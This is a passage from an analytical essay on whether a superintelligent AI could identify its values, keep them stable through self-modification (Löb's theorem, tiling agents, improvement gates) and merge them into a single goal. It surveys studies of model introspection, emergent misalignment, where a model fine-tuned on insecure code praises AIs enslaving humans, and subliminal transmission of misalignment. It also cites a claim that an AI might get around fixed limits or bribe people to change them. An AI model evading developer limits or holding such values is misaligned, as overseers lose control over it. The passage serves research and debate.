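Several final goals may fit the same drives. *Value Formation* treats this as mostly harmless for people, since any of those goals should fairly represent what the person wants. For an AI, some of the goals might involve killing everyone and others might not, which is one reason Ruthenis would rather remove an AI's drives than trust the final goal they produce.

An AI can sometimes test which of two possible goals it has by imagining a case where they conflict. Suppose an AI has a drive against killing, and everything it has done so far fits both valuing never killing anyone and valuing there being as few deaths as possible. Its planner can imagine a case in which killing one murderer would save five people. If the drive still pushes against killing, that is evidence that the AI values never killing anyone.

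But value compilation allows the AI to choose the second one anyway. Ruthenis describes someone who dislikes killing, decides that this is really because she dislikes people dying, and can then kill a serial killer. She would presumably still feel her original aversion, but she has decided that it was a clumsy way of preventing deaths and is mistaken in this case. That may be a good decision, but she didn't discover it by observing her drives more carefully.

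*Value systematization*, a similar account of how values become coherent, compares this to how beliefs do. Mathematicians came to see Euclid's geometry as a special case of a more general one, and a friend's odd behaviour may make sense once you learn their hidden motive. The friend really has a motive, so a guess about it can be wrong. But an AI's drives may have no underlying motive to guess at, only a history of what training rewarded. The AI could take that history to show its true purpose, but it would need a reason to care about what it was trained for.

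*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a single goal to find. It argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, respond to different things and operate in different contexts. It also argues that these values are mostly implicit and that no single utility function could replace them. This is a good reason to expect any short summary of a mind's values to leave something out. It is a weaker reason to think that no utility function could work, because a utility function can be extremely long and can take context into account. Ruthenis's process also doesn't depend on finding one goal that explains everything, since it may end with a list of goals.

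How an AI's drives respond to each situation, including imaginary ones, is a matter of fact, and a superintelligence should be far better than people at finding it out. How to extend those responses into general goals is partly a choice, and it's much less clear what being good at that would involve. The choice wouldn't matter if all the possible goals had the same implications for everything the AI was ever likely to do. But a superintelligence would probably do many things unlike anything in its training, and the implications are most likely to differ in those cases.

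### What if the planner is made of drives?

The discussion so far has treated the planner as a neutral investigator that studies the drives from outside. The shard-theory commenter thought the planner would more likely be a collection of drives itself. One might check memory for anything relevant to the goal, another might suggest five plans, and others might then compete over which to choose. Ruthenis agreed that planning uses many such shortcuts and that the planner probably grew out of them, but still saw it as something more, a systematic way of using whatever the AI knows explicitly.

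If the commenter is right, the drives would influence the investigation into what they are for. Ruthenis's model already allows for some of this. Someone who is afraid of a thing may avoid even considering plans that involve it, and someone who believes in spirits may refuse any line of thought that would lead them to stop believing. Drives that can interfere with reasoning in this way will influence the final result more than equally strong drives that can't. The planner can also skip the investigation by adopting a ready-made doctrine about what matters.

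An AI could try to correct for such biases by having a different system examine its drives. But the same drives could affect whether the AI accepts the findings.

The commenter also objected to the word "smallest" in the definition of the planner. Somebody who wants an ice cream within three hours does not search through every possible plan for the one most certain to succeed. If they did, they might spend all their money hiring friends to buy ice creams in different places. On this view, the mind in the model ends up pursuing its goals to extremes partly because its planner was defined as an extreme optimiser from the start.

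Ruthenis replied that a planner has to take into account the time and effort it spends planning, so it would not think very hard about an ice cream. Ruthenis also said that an earlier version of the model had worked without the minimising, and conceded that a drive might have a limit, such as a thousand ice creams, but thought the AI might still try to make as certain as possible of getting the thousand. The commenter still wanted a much clearer warning about the assumption.

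The objection weakens the claim that an AI would become a wrapper-mind more than the claim that it could discover its values. A planner that settles for good-enough plans can still observe its drives, imagine situations and notice patterns. But it might also settle for a good-enough account of its values and leave the remaining conflicts unresolved, as most people do.

### What language models can report about themselves

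Experiments on language models have started to test whether they can describe tendencies they have learned and notice what is going on inside them. An AI would need both abilities to work out its own values.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) studied decisions in which a model weighs several attributes against each other. For instance, a model choosing between flats might have learned to give low rent twice as much weight as quiet. The models could accurately report such weights as numbers. Extra training made their reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of complex decisions.

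A planner would need to know trade-offs like these to combine its goals. You can check a model's report about flats against the flats it picks, but if an AI reports what it would value in a situation unlike any it has met, there are no past choices to compare with the report.

Knowing about one tendency also doesn't seem to give a model knowledge of the others. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in new ways and examined when they could describe those behaviours without having been taught to. A tiny addition to the weights could produce this self-knowledge, and adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour. But the models represented their self-knowledge separately for each task, so an AI with thousands of drives might have to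 discover them one by one.

A model could describe itself accurately without introspecting, for example by repeating descriptions of language models from its training data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tried to rule this out by changing models' internal activity and testing whether they noticed. He recorded a model's activity when it was asked about a particular word and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing the word. He then told the model that a thought might be injected into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

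At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought when there was none. Sometimes it denied noticing anything although the pattern was clearly affecting it. With the pattern for "ocean", for example, it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

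This test is stricter than self-alignment requires. The planner in Ruthenis's model learns about drives partly by watching what the AI does, so an AI could learn a lot about its values from its own outputs, as people do from their diaries and bank statements. Opus 4.1 is also much less capable than the models that Chen and colleagues used for their automated alignment research. Lindsey found that the two most capable models he tested did best, but there was no clear trend among the others.

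In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's answers, where it made no sense, and asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before that answer, it accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have checked its earlier internal state to see whether it had meant to say the word. This ability is useful for an AI trying to understand its own actions, but somebody who could alter that state could mislead the AI about what it had intended.

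Training affects these reports a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models whose weights are public, mainly one called Gemma3-27B. Removing the part of its internal activity associated with refusing requests had a large effect:

| | Original model | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injected thought | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detects it and names it correctly | 4.6% | 24.1% |
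| Claims to detect one when there is none | 0% | 7.3% |

One likely explanation is that developers train models to deny having thoughts, which hides the models' ability to detect them. But training also seems to create the ability. Before the later stages of its training, the same model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a second model, the ability first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. An AI's answer about its own values could therefore reflect how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

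An AI might do better to study itself with tools. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a separate system trained to read a model's internal activity and answer questions about it. In a version of Lindsey's test, this decoder named relevant concepts much more often than the model did, although nobody had trained it on injected concepts. If the same is true of values, an AI would learn more by examining a copy of itself with such a tool than by asking itself what it wants.

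## Could it be sure that a changed version of itself would keep its values?

Suppose an AI has worked out what it values and now wants to make itself more intelligent. Before it switches to a new version, it wants to know that the new version will care about the same things. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, compares this to delegating work to someone else. Unlike an employer hiring a recruit, the AI can decide exactly what its successor will be like, but the successor will be much more intelligent than the AI itself. It doesn't help much that the successor is in some sense the same AI, because the AI still has to predict its future self, as it does any other part of its environment.

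A mathematical proof would be the best possible assurance. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an AI could have one. They imagined agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further agents in turn. Yudkowsky's announcement of the work, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls them tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem of logic obstructs the most obvious way of building such agents.

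### Why the AI can't simply prove it

Suppose an AI has a goal G and follows a very cautious rule of acting only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve G. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The AI plans to build a successor with the same goal, rule and formal system.

The AI can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it wants the successor to think of things it wouldn't have thought of. It has to reason in general terms that the successor will do only what the formal system T proves will achieve the goal G, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore achieve G.

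The problem is the claim that whatever T proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that accepting this claim means endorsing every judgement the successor might ever make, which is much more than accepting one of them. The AI also has to do this using T itself.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible for any formal system worth using. Write □P for "T proves P". The theorem is:

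if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. The proof of this result uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P.

1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. If T proves L, it also proves □L, because it can check its own proof. From L and □L together it gets P. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves □L → □P.
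3. Combining this with the first line, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is just L, so T has proved L.
5. T therefore proves □L as well, and from □L → P it gets P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If T proves, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it, then T proves this for P too. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 0 = 1. A system that proves this can prove anything, so its approval of a successor would give no assurance about that successor.

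The AI can still endorse a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true", let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. The chain ends with the fifth successor, which reasons in T₀. The successors may be faster and know far more about the world, but each has to use a weaker logic than the one before it, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

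### What it could settle for

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found some partial ways round the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two of their constructions, in which each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next without their logic ever falling below a chosen level. It calls the constructions clever but with "a nonstandard flavor", and suggests a plainer method. The AI could restrict which parts of its code its successor may rewrite, so that the successor could think freely but not act freely. The AI would then have to judge particular proposals, which is a more manageable kind of trust.

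Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher behind the *Metagoals* proposal, doubts that the unchangeable parts of an AI would stay unchanged. Goertzel (2024) expects an advanced AI's adaptable parts to find ways around the fixed ones, or the AI to persuade or bribe somebody else to change them. He is thinking mainly of limits that developers impose. An AI that chose the restriction to protect its own values would have less reason to get around it, though if it had many drives, some of them might still lead it to try.

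Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) observes that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics to which Löb's theorem applies once the agent can reason about itself. It offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up something the proof above relied on, such as the step from proving a statement to proving that it is provable.

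A reasoner with limited time and memory still faces this problem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb’s theorem for reasoners that can only write and check proofs up to a certain length.

Most of the other replies involve giving up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues let a system assign probabilities to statements, including ones about its own probabilities. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the system gave it 30% and was certain that it had, it would have to conclude that the sentence was true and give it 100%. It can avoid this contradiction by giving the sentence exactly 50% and remaining unsure whether its own probability is slightly above or slightly below 50%. The system can then trust its own judgements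 to within any margin, however small, but not exactly.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A reasoner using this method comes to expect that its later opinions will be better than its current ones. It also becomes confident that its own reasoning is consistent, although it can't prove this. This resembles the trust people ordinarily have in their own future thinking. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and they cover only what the reasoner will believe, so they don't extend to what it will want.

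Even a proof might not give the AI certainty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof about the physical world has to start from assumed probabilities about what the agent observes and how reliable its memory is, so it can be no more reliable than a statistical calculation. For instance, a proof that a successor will achieve G might assume that its chips work as designed, but chips sometimes fail. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts this kind of limit, and aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification.

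This seems the best answer to the obstacle. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty, and people manage without it when they go to sleep and trust whoever wakes up. But an AI may have to trust itself through a very large number of changes, and a level of confidence that is high enough for one change may be far too low for a million.

### Tests that a successor could pass

Without proof, the AI would have to rely on tests. It could build a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether any gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

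They proved that none can, by constructing a program that contains the gate. The program runs the gate on itself, sees the decision and does the opposite of what the decision implied:

| The gate's decision | What the program then does | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Behaves badly | It accepted a change for the worse |
| Reject | Behaves well | It rejected an improvement |

The same limit applies to a gate that makes its decisions partly at random, even if it only has to be right two times out of three. It also applies to a procedure that only has to find one improvement on a list that contains some.

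The theorem is less of a threat to self-alignment than it sounds, because it concerns a gate that has to be right about every possible program, including ones written to defeat it. An AI could use a gate that rejects every doubtful change. This gate would reject some improvements, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must ever accept a bad change. The AI would also be writing the candidates itself and has no obvious reason to design them to defeat the gate, though a search through many designs could still turn up one that exploits it by accident.

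Moser and colleagues also consider a gate with an easier task, which runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a limited list. This gate can check every candidate and reliably find one that improves the test score. But they construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. For example, suppose the gate tests each new version for a day, and each version behaves slightly better than the last on that day but slightly worse afterwards. After fifty updates, the AI would behave much worse overall than the original, despite excellent test results.

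Experiments with self-modifying programs have found a related problem. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier projects had favoured the versions with the best scores on programming tests, assuming these would also lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score was an unreliable guide to its potential for further improvement. This problem arose even in programming, which is much easier to test than values are.

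### A thousand changes

Small risks add up over many independent changes, as already noted, and an AI might make far more than a hundred of them. The chance that its values survive them all is then:

| Chance that one change preserves the values | After 1,000 changes | After 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99% | 90% |

To make ten times as many changes at the same overall risk, the AI has to cut the risk of each change to about a tenth. For a 90% chance of keeping its values through a million changes, each change can have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of altering them.

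It isn't clear what counts as one change. If the AI redesigns itself a dozen times, and each redesign has a 0.999 chance of preserving its values, it has about a 99% chance of keeping them throughout. If every small adjustment to its weights counts, it might make a million changes in an afternoon, though most would be far too small to remove a value outright.

The figures in the table also assume that the AI never notices or repairs a mistake. Suppose it keeps a copy of its original self and compares each new version with it. One change in a thousand still damages its values, but the AI catches and undoes 99 out of 100 of these, so only one change in 100,000 does lasting damage. The chance that its values survive a thousand changes rises from 37% to 99%.

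Computers already preserve files in a similar way. If a system keeps three copies of a file and restores it by majority vote, it loses data only when at least two copies are damaged at the same time. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of damage, the chance of that is about three in a million. An AI could protect a written statement of its values this way indefinitely. But a successor with a perfect copy would still have to interpret it correctly and care about it.

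It also matters which earlier version the AI compares each new version with. Suppose it could measure how far its values had moved, each change moved them by one unit, and it tolerated a difference of up to two units. If it compared each version only with the one before, it would approve every change. After a thousand changes, its values could have moved a thousand units if every change went in the same direction, or roughly 32 if the directions were random. If it compared each version with the original, its values could never drift more than two units.

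But the original has to be able to judge its distant successors. By the nine-hundredth version, it might be like a schoolchild marking a doctoral thesis, able to spot a spelling mistake but not a subtle error in the argument. The original and its successor may not even use the same concepts, which brings back the problem of values that refer to things the AI no longer believes exist.

Mistakes that aren't independent can also make things worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the comparison can't detect the kind of damage that the AI's changes tend to cause. The overall chance that its values survive a thousand changes then falls from 99% to about 96%. As long as that 5% chance remains, making the comparison more accurate in other respects can't raise the figure above about 97%.

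### Small mistakes by the AI itself

Besides the bad luck and poor tests already discussed, an AI that wants to keep its values could fail to do so by choosing badly. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues showed that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that judges each modification by its current utility function. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak studied agents that are slightly less than perfectly rational.

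In their model, the agent gets between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and gives later value less weight, according to a discount factor γ (gamma). With γ = 0.99, a unit of value counts for 1% less for each step it is delayed. The total discounted value an agent can expect is then at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 units.

The agent also makes small mistakes. Its choices may fall short of the best possible plan by up to ε (epsilon) units, as judged at the start. If it can modify itself, the worst it can have lost by step t, measured from that step onwards, is

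min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 15 |
| 689 | 100 |

The loss grows because the agent, at the start, gives little weight to distant disasters. At step 1, losing all 100 units from step 689 onwards counts as a loss of just under 0.1. An agent whose plans can fall short of the best by 0.1 could therefore choose a modification that ruins everything from step 689 and still be within that margin by its original standards. An equally fallible agent that couldn't modify itself would not deteriorate in this way.

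Other kinds of imperfection do much less damage. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that always choose the action they believe is best, but whose beliefs about the world or utility functions are slightly wrong. These agents lose some value, but the possible loss doesn't grow with time. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 at each step, the largest possible loss is 0.2 units at both step 1 and step 10,000. Such an agent never chooses a modification that looks worse by its almost correct standards, so its errors don't build on each other.

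This suggests that slightly careless planning is more dangerous to an AI than slightly mistaken knowledge. But these are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say their results do not mean that every such agent will do this badly. The agent in the model can rewrite itself completely at any step, and nobody outside can correct it. It also discounts the future, and the less it discounts, the more slowly it can deteriorate. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason properly about its own fallibility would be more reluctant to modify itself. A superintelligence could presumably reason this way, and it could also decide to treat any change to its values as far more serious than its other decisions.

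### Might the goals settle down?

Goertzel has been more hopeful than most that an AI's goals could survive self-modification, at least approximately. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) discusses goal drift, in which an AI revises its code and ends up with different goals by accident. He suggested that important goals might plausibly be preserved, but warned readers that his mathematics didn't prove anything.

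Part of his reasoning concerns an AI that wants to improve its goal G while staying true to its spirit, so it replaces G with a better version G₁, then G₂, and so on. The series might converge, like the stages in drawing a fractal snowflake, where the first few drawings look quite different but the hundredth and hundred-and-first look almost the same. If it does, an AI that had already revised itself many times could expect further revisions to change its goals very little, but an AI near the beginning, with goals like a person's, would have no such assurance.

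Goertzel's 2024 proposal gives this idea a more definite form, using the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process by which the AI revises its goals, and d(x, y) the distance between two possible sets of goals. If there is a number c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for every x and y, then repeated revision converges on a single set of goals that F leaves unchanged. Suppose that c is 0.8 and the first revision moves the goals by 10 units. The next can move them by at most 8, the one after by at most 6.4, and all the revisions together by at most 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

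So the goals do settle, but perhaps far from where they began. The theorem also implies that F leaves only one set of goals unchanged, so two AIs that started with opposite goals and revised them using F would end up with the same goals. An AI that wants to keep its present values could do so only if the revision process itself contained them, and it would then need to be sure that it had written that process correctly.

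Goertzel applies the theorem to probabilities over an AI's possible states, which is more complicated than this example, and he describes his proofs as rough sketches. He hopes to bias an AI strongly towards stable goals by giving it a further goal about how to manage its goals, but he doesn't promise that this will guarantee stability. A commenter on the 2008 post argued that adding this sort of goal would make a helpful AI a little less helpful, because it would use some of its resources to protect its goals.

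### Discoveries that the AI can't plan for

An AI's values might also change when it isn't modifying itself. Anna Salamon made this objection in the discussion under *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, in reply to Steven Byrnes's point that AGIs will be able to modify themselves in ways people can't. She granted this but guessed, without much confidence, that an AI still couldn't keep control of its own mind without some tradeoff.

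Salamon compares this problem to ones that people and organisations face. A ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power. A company that hires brilliant young scientists to be creative often has to spend a lot to keep them from disrupting its purpose. An intelligent mind faces a similar risk from its own thinking, since it thinks in order to find things it didn't expect. To be safe, it would have to foresee enough about its discoveries to know that none of them would upset its goals, but if it could foresee that much, it would hardly need to make them. Salamon also wonders whether mathematics might, in effect, contain alien minds that would start running inside an AI as it reasoned about them.

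The best reply in that thread is that an AI judges its plans by its current preferences and so won't plan to give them up. This works well for changes the AI chooses, but not for changes that are a side effect of learning something, because the AI never gets to compare its current mind with the one it is about to have.

The discussion of *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* uses the term "deep change" for the most worrying cases, in which things that a mind would have considered core or fundamental change. This is different from getting more data about a question the mind was already asking. For example, someone who has always looked after their own future might become convinced by a philosophical argument that there is no lasting self. The words "look after my future" would then mean something different to them, even though the words themselves hadn't changed.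 A goal that an AI had written down and locked away could lose its meaning in the same way.

As a precaution, an AI could let a copy of itself study a strange new idea first and watch what happened to the copy. It could also avoid certain subjects. But these precautions take time and leave some things undiscovered, and Salamon claimed only that stability would require some sacrifice. She said she was really not sure how large that sacrifice would be for a very powerful AI. The objection is hard to test because nobody can list the discoveries that a superintelligence would make.

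### What happens when people edit today's models

People already change the values of AI systems by training them further, and the results are often not what they intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praising the idea of AIs enslaving humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers.

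Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flawed code can't have been the whole cause. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would put a flaw in somebody's program without telling them. A version of the research published in *Nature* in 2026 reported that the rate of misaligned answers reached 50% in some cases.

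An AI that retrained itself to be better at one narrow task could damage its values in the same way, and a test of that task would not reveal the damage. The damage may be easy to repair once somebody notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns in a model's internal activity that were linked to the change, and reversed the change by training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour. Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which a single change can be quite risky and checking for damage can remove much of the risk.

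*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, found that values can also spread through data that has nothing to do with them. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then trained a student model on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another version, the teacher was a misaligned model, and the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of questions.

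The effect appeared only when the teacher and the student started from the same or very similar weights. When they do, a small adjustment that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways.

This could help an AI that wants a faithful successor. If it trained a near copy of itself, it might pass on values it had never managed to put into words. But it might also pass on a tendency it was trying to get rid of, and it could read every line of the training data without finding the cause. If it built a successor with a new design, neither the values nor the tendency would be passed on this way.

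These experiments all changed models crudely. The researchers adjusted many of a model's weights until its outputs matched some examples, without knowing what each weight was for. A superintelligence that understood its weights might be able to change its programming skills and leave everything else alone, or design a successor in which values and skills were separate. It might therefore avoid the side effects of today's training. Löb's theorem, however, applies to any mind that reasons in a formal system, no matter how intelligent it is. Salamon's problem might even get worse with intelligence, since a more intelligent mind makes more discoveries. The experiments matter most for an AI that is not yet superintelligent and can change itself only with something like today's training.

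## Would a mind with many values want to merge them into one goal?

An AI that knew its values and could build a faithful successor might still prefer to keep those values separate. To merge them, it would have to rank every possible outcome on a single scale, settling in advance every trade-off between friendship, music and whatever else it cared about. It could still let a good argument change the ranking later, so merging values is different from fixing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, touched on this difference in the discussion of nostalgebraist's sequel. He compared wrapper-minds to the tyrannical souls in Plato's *Republic*, in which one desire rules all the others. But he thought Plato emphasized the single desire more, whereas the important thing about a wrapper-mind is that arguments can't change its goal.

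Ruthenis makes the boldest claim in favour of merging: "At the limit of optimality, everything wants to be a wrapper-mind." Ruthenis argues that a mind with many drives makes inconsistent choices that others can exploit, wastes time settling conflicts among them, and copes badly with situations unlike the ones that formed its drives.

### Money pumps

Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Spain to one in Italy, Italy to France, and France to Spain. They have booked Spain. A travel agent offers to switch them to France for £1, then to Italy for another £1, then back to Spain for another. They accept each time because they prefer the new holiday to the one they have. They end up with their original holiday and £3 less, and the agent can repeat the trades, in what philosophers call a money pump.

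It can't happen to anybody with a single ranking, because a ranking can't be circular. The traveller could also avoid it by considering where all three trades lead together, but only if they expected the offers. An AI with circular preferences would have a decent reason to make them consistent.

A mind with many values is more likely to have gaps in its preferences than to have preferences that go in a circle. For example, someone might prefer a violin to the same violin with a scratch, but be unable to say whether a small boat is better or worse than either. They don't think the boat and the unscratched violin are equally good. If they did, they would prefer the boat to the scratched violin, and they don't. Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete.

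A money pump could exploit the gap unless the owner follows a simple rule, which is never to accept anything worse than something they have already given up. Without the rule, they could swap the violin for the boat and then the boat for the scratched violin, having no objection to either trade, and end up with a worse version of what they began with.

| The owner has | Offer | Without the rule | With the rule |
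|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | May accept | May accept |
| B, having given up A | A− | May accept, and ends with A− | Refuses, because A− is worse than A, and keeps B |

The owner who follows the rule never has to decide whether boats are better than violins. Elliott Thornley relies on a rule of this kind in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues against a common belief among writers on AI that mathematical theorems show an agent must either act as though it maximises expected utility or sometimes choose an option plainly worse than another available to it. The best-known theorem, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assumes that the agent has no gaps in its preferences, so it can't be evidence that an agent must get rid of such gaps.

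Oddly, the rule can make two people with identical tastes choose differently only because of their histories. Suppose each owns the boat, but one gave up the violin for it and the other inherited the boat. If someone offers them the scratched violin, the first has to refuse and the second can accept. Some philosophers would call this difference irrational, though neither person has lost anything.

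Avoiding the trap also depends on memory, which could matter to an AI that builds successors. Suppose the AI swaps the violin for the boat, then passes on the boat and its preferences, but not its records. The successor doesn't know that anyone ever gave up the violin, so it may swap the boat for the scratched one. Together they have then traded a violin for a worse one, even though neither fell into the trap on its own. The AI can prevent this by passing on its records, which is much easier than ranking everything.

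Sami Petersen formalized the idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) and proved that an agent can follow it through a long series of choices without falling into such traps. He also considered whether the agent would gradually come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Once the owner has given up the violin, for instance, they treat the boat as better than the scratched violin, and thousands of trades might produce thousands of such commitments. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that there are limits to it. A ranking formed this way would also depend on the order in which the offers happened to arrive, so it would not be what people usually mean by an AI working out what it really wants.

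### Getting more of everything

The better argument for consistency is that an AI acting on one drive and then another can waste its resources even without a clever trader to exploit it.

Suppose an AI values both saving lives and putting on concerts, and has a budget in each of two cities. Either budget could save 100 lives. In the first city, the money that saves one life could pay for ten concerts, and in the second it could pay for only two. The AI's concern for lives happens to be more active in the first city, and its love of music in the second, so it follows the first plan in this table:

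| Plan | Lives saved | Concerts |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the first city, concerts in the second | 100 | 200 |
| Concerts in the first city, lives in the second | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lives in both | 200 | 0 |
| Concerts in both | 0 | 1,200 |

Swapping the two budgets would give it 800 more concerts without causing any more deaths. An AI that noticed this would want to stop its drives from making decisions separately, however it weighed lives against music.

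There is a general result behind the example. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the amounts of each thing the AI values, and suppose that it can mix its plans, by dividing its money differently or by drawing lots. Then for any plan that wastes nothing, meaning that no other plan gives more of one thing without giving less of another, there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative, for which the plan gives the highest possible value of

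w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

A mind with many values that wasted nothing would therefore act, at least on that set of options, as if it were pursuing one goal. I think this is most of what is right in the claim that everything wants to be a wrapper-mind.

But the AI doesn't have to know the weights, or even have any, before it chooses. If it picks the second plan in the table, its choice fits every exchange rate between two and ten concerts per life. It could have reached that plan by throwing out the wasteful one and tossing a coin. With more choices, the range gets narrower. If the AI had budgets in a thousand cities, with rates spread evenly from two to ten, an efficient plan would usually fit only exchange rates within about a hundredth of a concert of each other. An observer might then think the AI had very precise views on the value of music, when it had only coordinated its spending and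 settled the rest arbitrarily.

So efficiency gives an AI a reason to coordinate its values, but not a reason to choose any particular exchange rate between them. A mind with no prior view on the rate would have to make one up.

### Would the parts of a mind agree to merge?

In 2019 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, suggested picturing a mind with incomplete preferences as a committee. Each member has a complete ranking of the options, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. The violin's owner might contain one part that cares about music and another that cares about sailing. The owner then wouldn't swap the violin for the boat or the boat for the violin, because one part would object to each swap.

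Wentworth later turned against the picture. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would often do better by agreeing on a complete ranking. To see why, suppose that two changes might come up, with the following effects on a person's friendship and work drives (the numbers are invented):

| | Friendship drive | Work drive |
|---|---|---|
| First change | +5 | −1 |
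| Second change | −1 | +5 |
| Both changes | +4 | +4 |

If each drive can veto anything that harms it, neither change happens and neither drive gains anything. If they agree to allow both changes, each gains 4. Even if only one change will come up, and each is equally likely, each drive still gains 2 on average by agreeing. Every such agreement settles a comparison that the committee had left open, and enough agreements would settle all of these comparisons.

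This is probably the best reason an AI would have to merge some of its values, because it comes from those values themselves. An AI that favors whatever advances all its drives should welcome the deal. This reasoning also avoids a problem with adding up activation strengths, since the AI only has to compare gains and losses within each drive and doesn't have to put friendship and work on the same scale.

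It is less clear how far the deals would go. The friendship drive is hardly active for much of the week, so it would have little influence over a deal. If the AI's planner negotiates for it, how the drive's interests are represented depends on the planner's guess at what the drive was for. The deal also has to be binding. A drive that has already had its share of the benefit may resist just as strongly when it has to give something up, much as a person who promises on Friday to work all of Sunday may still not want to when Sunday comes. An AI that can modify itself could enforce the deal, but it would then face the same risks as with any other self-modification.

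There is also usually more than one possible deal between two drives. The friendship and work drives could both gain from terms that favour work or from terms that favour friendship, and nothing in either drive settles which terms are right. A deal is also only useful if it covers a conflict that is likely to come up. An AI that will never have to choose between boats and violins gains nothing from ranking them.

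Quintin Pope, one of the founders of shard theory, suggested in a comment under nostalgebraist's sequel that for humans, maximising expected utility would look like "a negotiated equilibrium across our entire distribution over diverse values". A fair deal among someone's values needn't sacrifice any of them to a narrow idea of what the person really wants. This makes merging sound much less alarming than the paperclip maximiser and the other worst cases that people tend to associate with expected utility maximisation. If he is right, the danger in a merger is that the AI might negotiate badly, for example by overlooking a value, which would then have no weight in the result.

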